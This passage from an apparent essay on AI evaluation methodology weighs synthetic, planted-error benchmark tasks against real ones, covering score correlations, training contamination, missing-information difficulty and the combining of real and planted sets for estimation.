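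A correlation between synthetic and real scores is valid only for models with a similar amount of practice on the generator. The 0.94 correlation in SciCoQA could fall if developers trained only some of the models on planted code mismatches. Generating tasks from new seeds doesn't solve this problem. Keeping families of tasks secret helps more, and Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private. But a developer can still train on similar tasks, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles.

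Training can also make a model's failure on a test better evidence that it lacks an ability. If the model still fails after extensive practice on a family of tasks, unfamiliarity with the format can't be the reason.

### When artificiality helps and when it misleads

The strongest argument for artificial tasks is that real tasks can't separate causes. Real patients who write in plain language also differ in what they ask and how much detail they give. Xu and colleagues kept the medical question the same and changed only the wording, so they could attribute the difference in completeness to that change. The difference was small, about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and would have been very hard to isolate in 300 real posts. An experiment like this doesn't need to resemble everyday use, just as a physicist can learn about gravity by dropping objects in a vacuum.

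Synthetic tasks can also cover work for which no real examples are available. The public conversations that Wan and colleagues searched supplied enough prompts for only 143 of 2,087 work activities, while their synthetic prompts cover all of them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found hardly any reported mismatches outside computer science, so they had to plant mismatches for physics and biology. However, researchers can check synthetic tasks only where they have real ones to compare. The correlation of 0.94 was measured using real cases mostly from computer science, and nobody knows whether it also holds for physics.

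Another advantage of planted errors is that designers can create new ones at any time, although the tasks may not be entirely new to the model. In SciCoQA, most models did worst on the most recent papers, which were largely absent from their training data. With a planted error, a model that remembers the original code may notice the edit without understanding the paper.

The strongest argument against synthetic tasks is that designers can only reproduce the features of real problems that someone has identified. Researchers ran solvers on random 3-SAT formulas for about two decades before they began to measure the community structure of industrial formulas. Clause density was an excellent way to adjust the difficulty of random formulas, but industrial users rarely have problems of that kind. Designers of AI tests may be missing a similar feature of office work or laboratory science. A high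 correlation between today's models' scores on synthetic and real tasks wouldn't reveal the missing feature if those models all handle it equally badly.

Planted tasks also tend to deliberately leave out the difficulty of missing information, because the designer has to make sure that the task has an answer and that the system has what it needs to find it. Wan and colleagues, for example, discarded synthetic prompts that did not contain all the information required for an answer. This is sensible for a test, but finding out what is missing, and whom to ask, is a large part of many jobs. Designers can also plant this difficulty, as Zhang and Li did by removing the evidence from their datasets. That tests whether a model notices that information is missing, but does not test whether the model can obtain it.

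A designer can combine real and planted tasks. With 92 real mismatches, a score of 46.7% has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is too large to separate most leading models. With 543 planted mismatches, the error shrinks to about four points, but the score is too high. The designer can therefore use the planted set to find which model is better and which kinds of error each one misses, and the real set to estimate how far the planted scores overstate performance. Correcting scores with this estimate will be reliable only while the planted cases, the real cases and the models' training stay similar to those used to make it.
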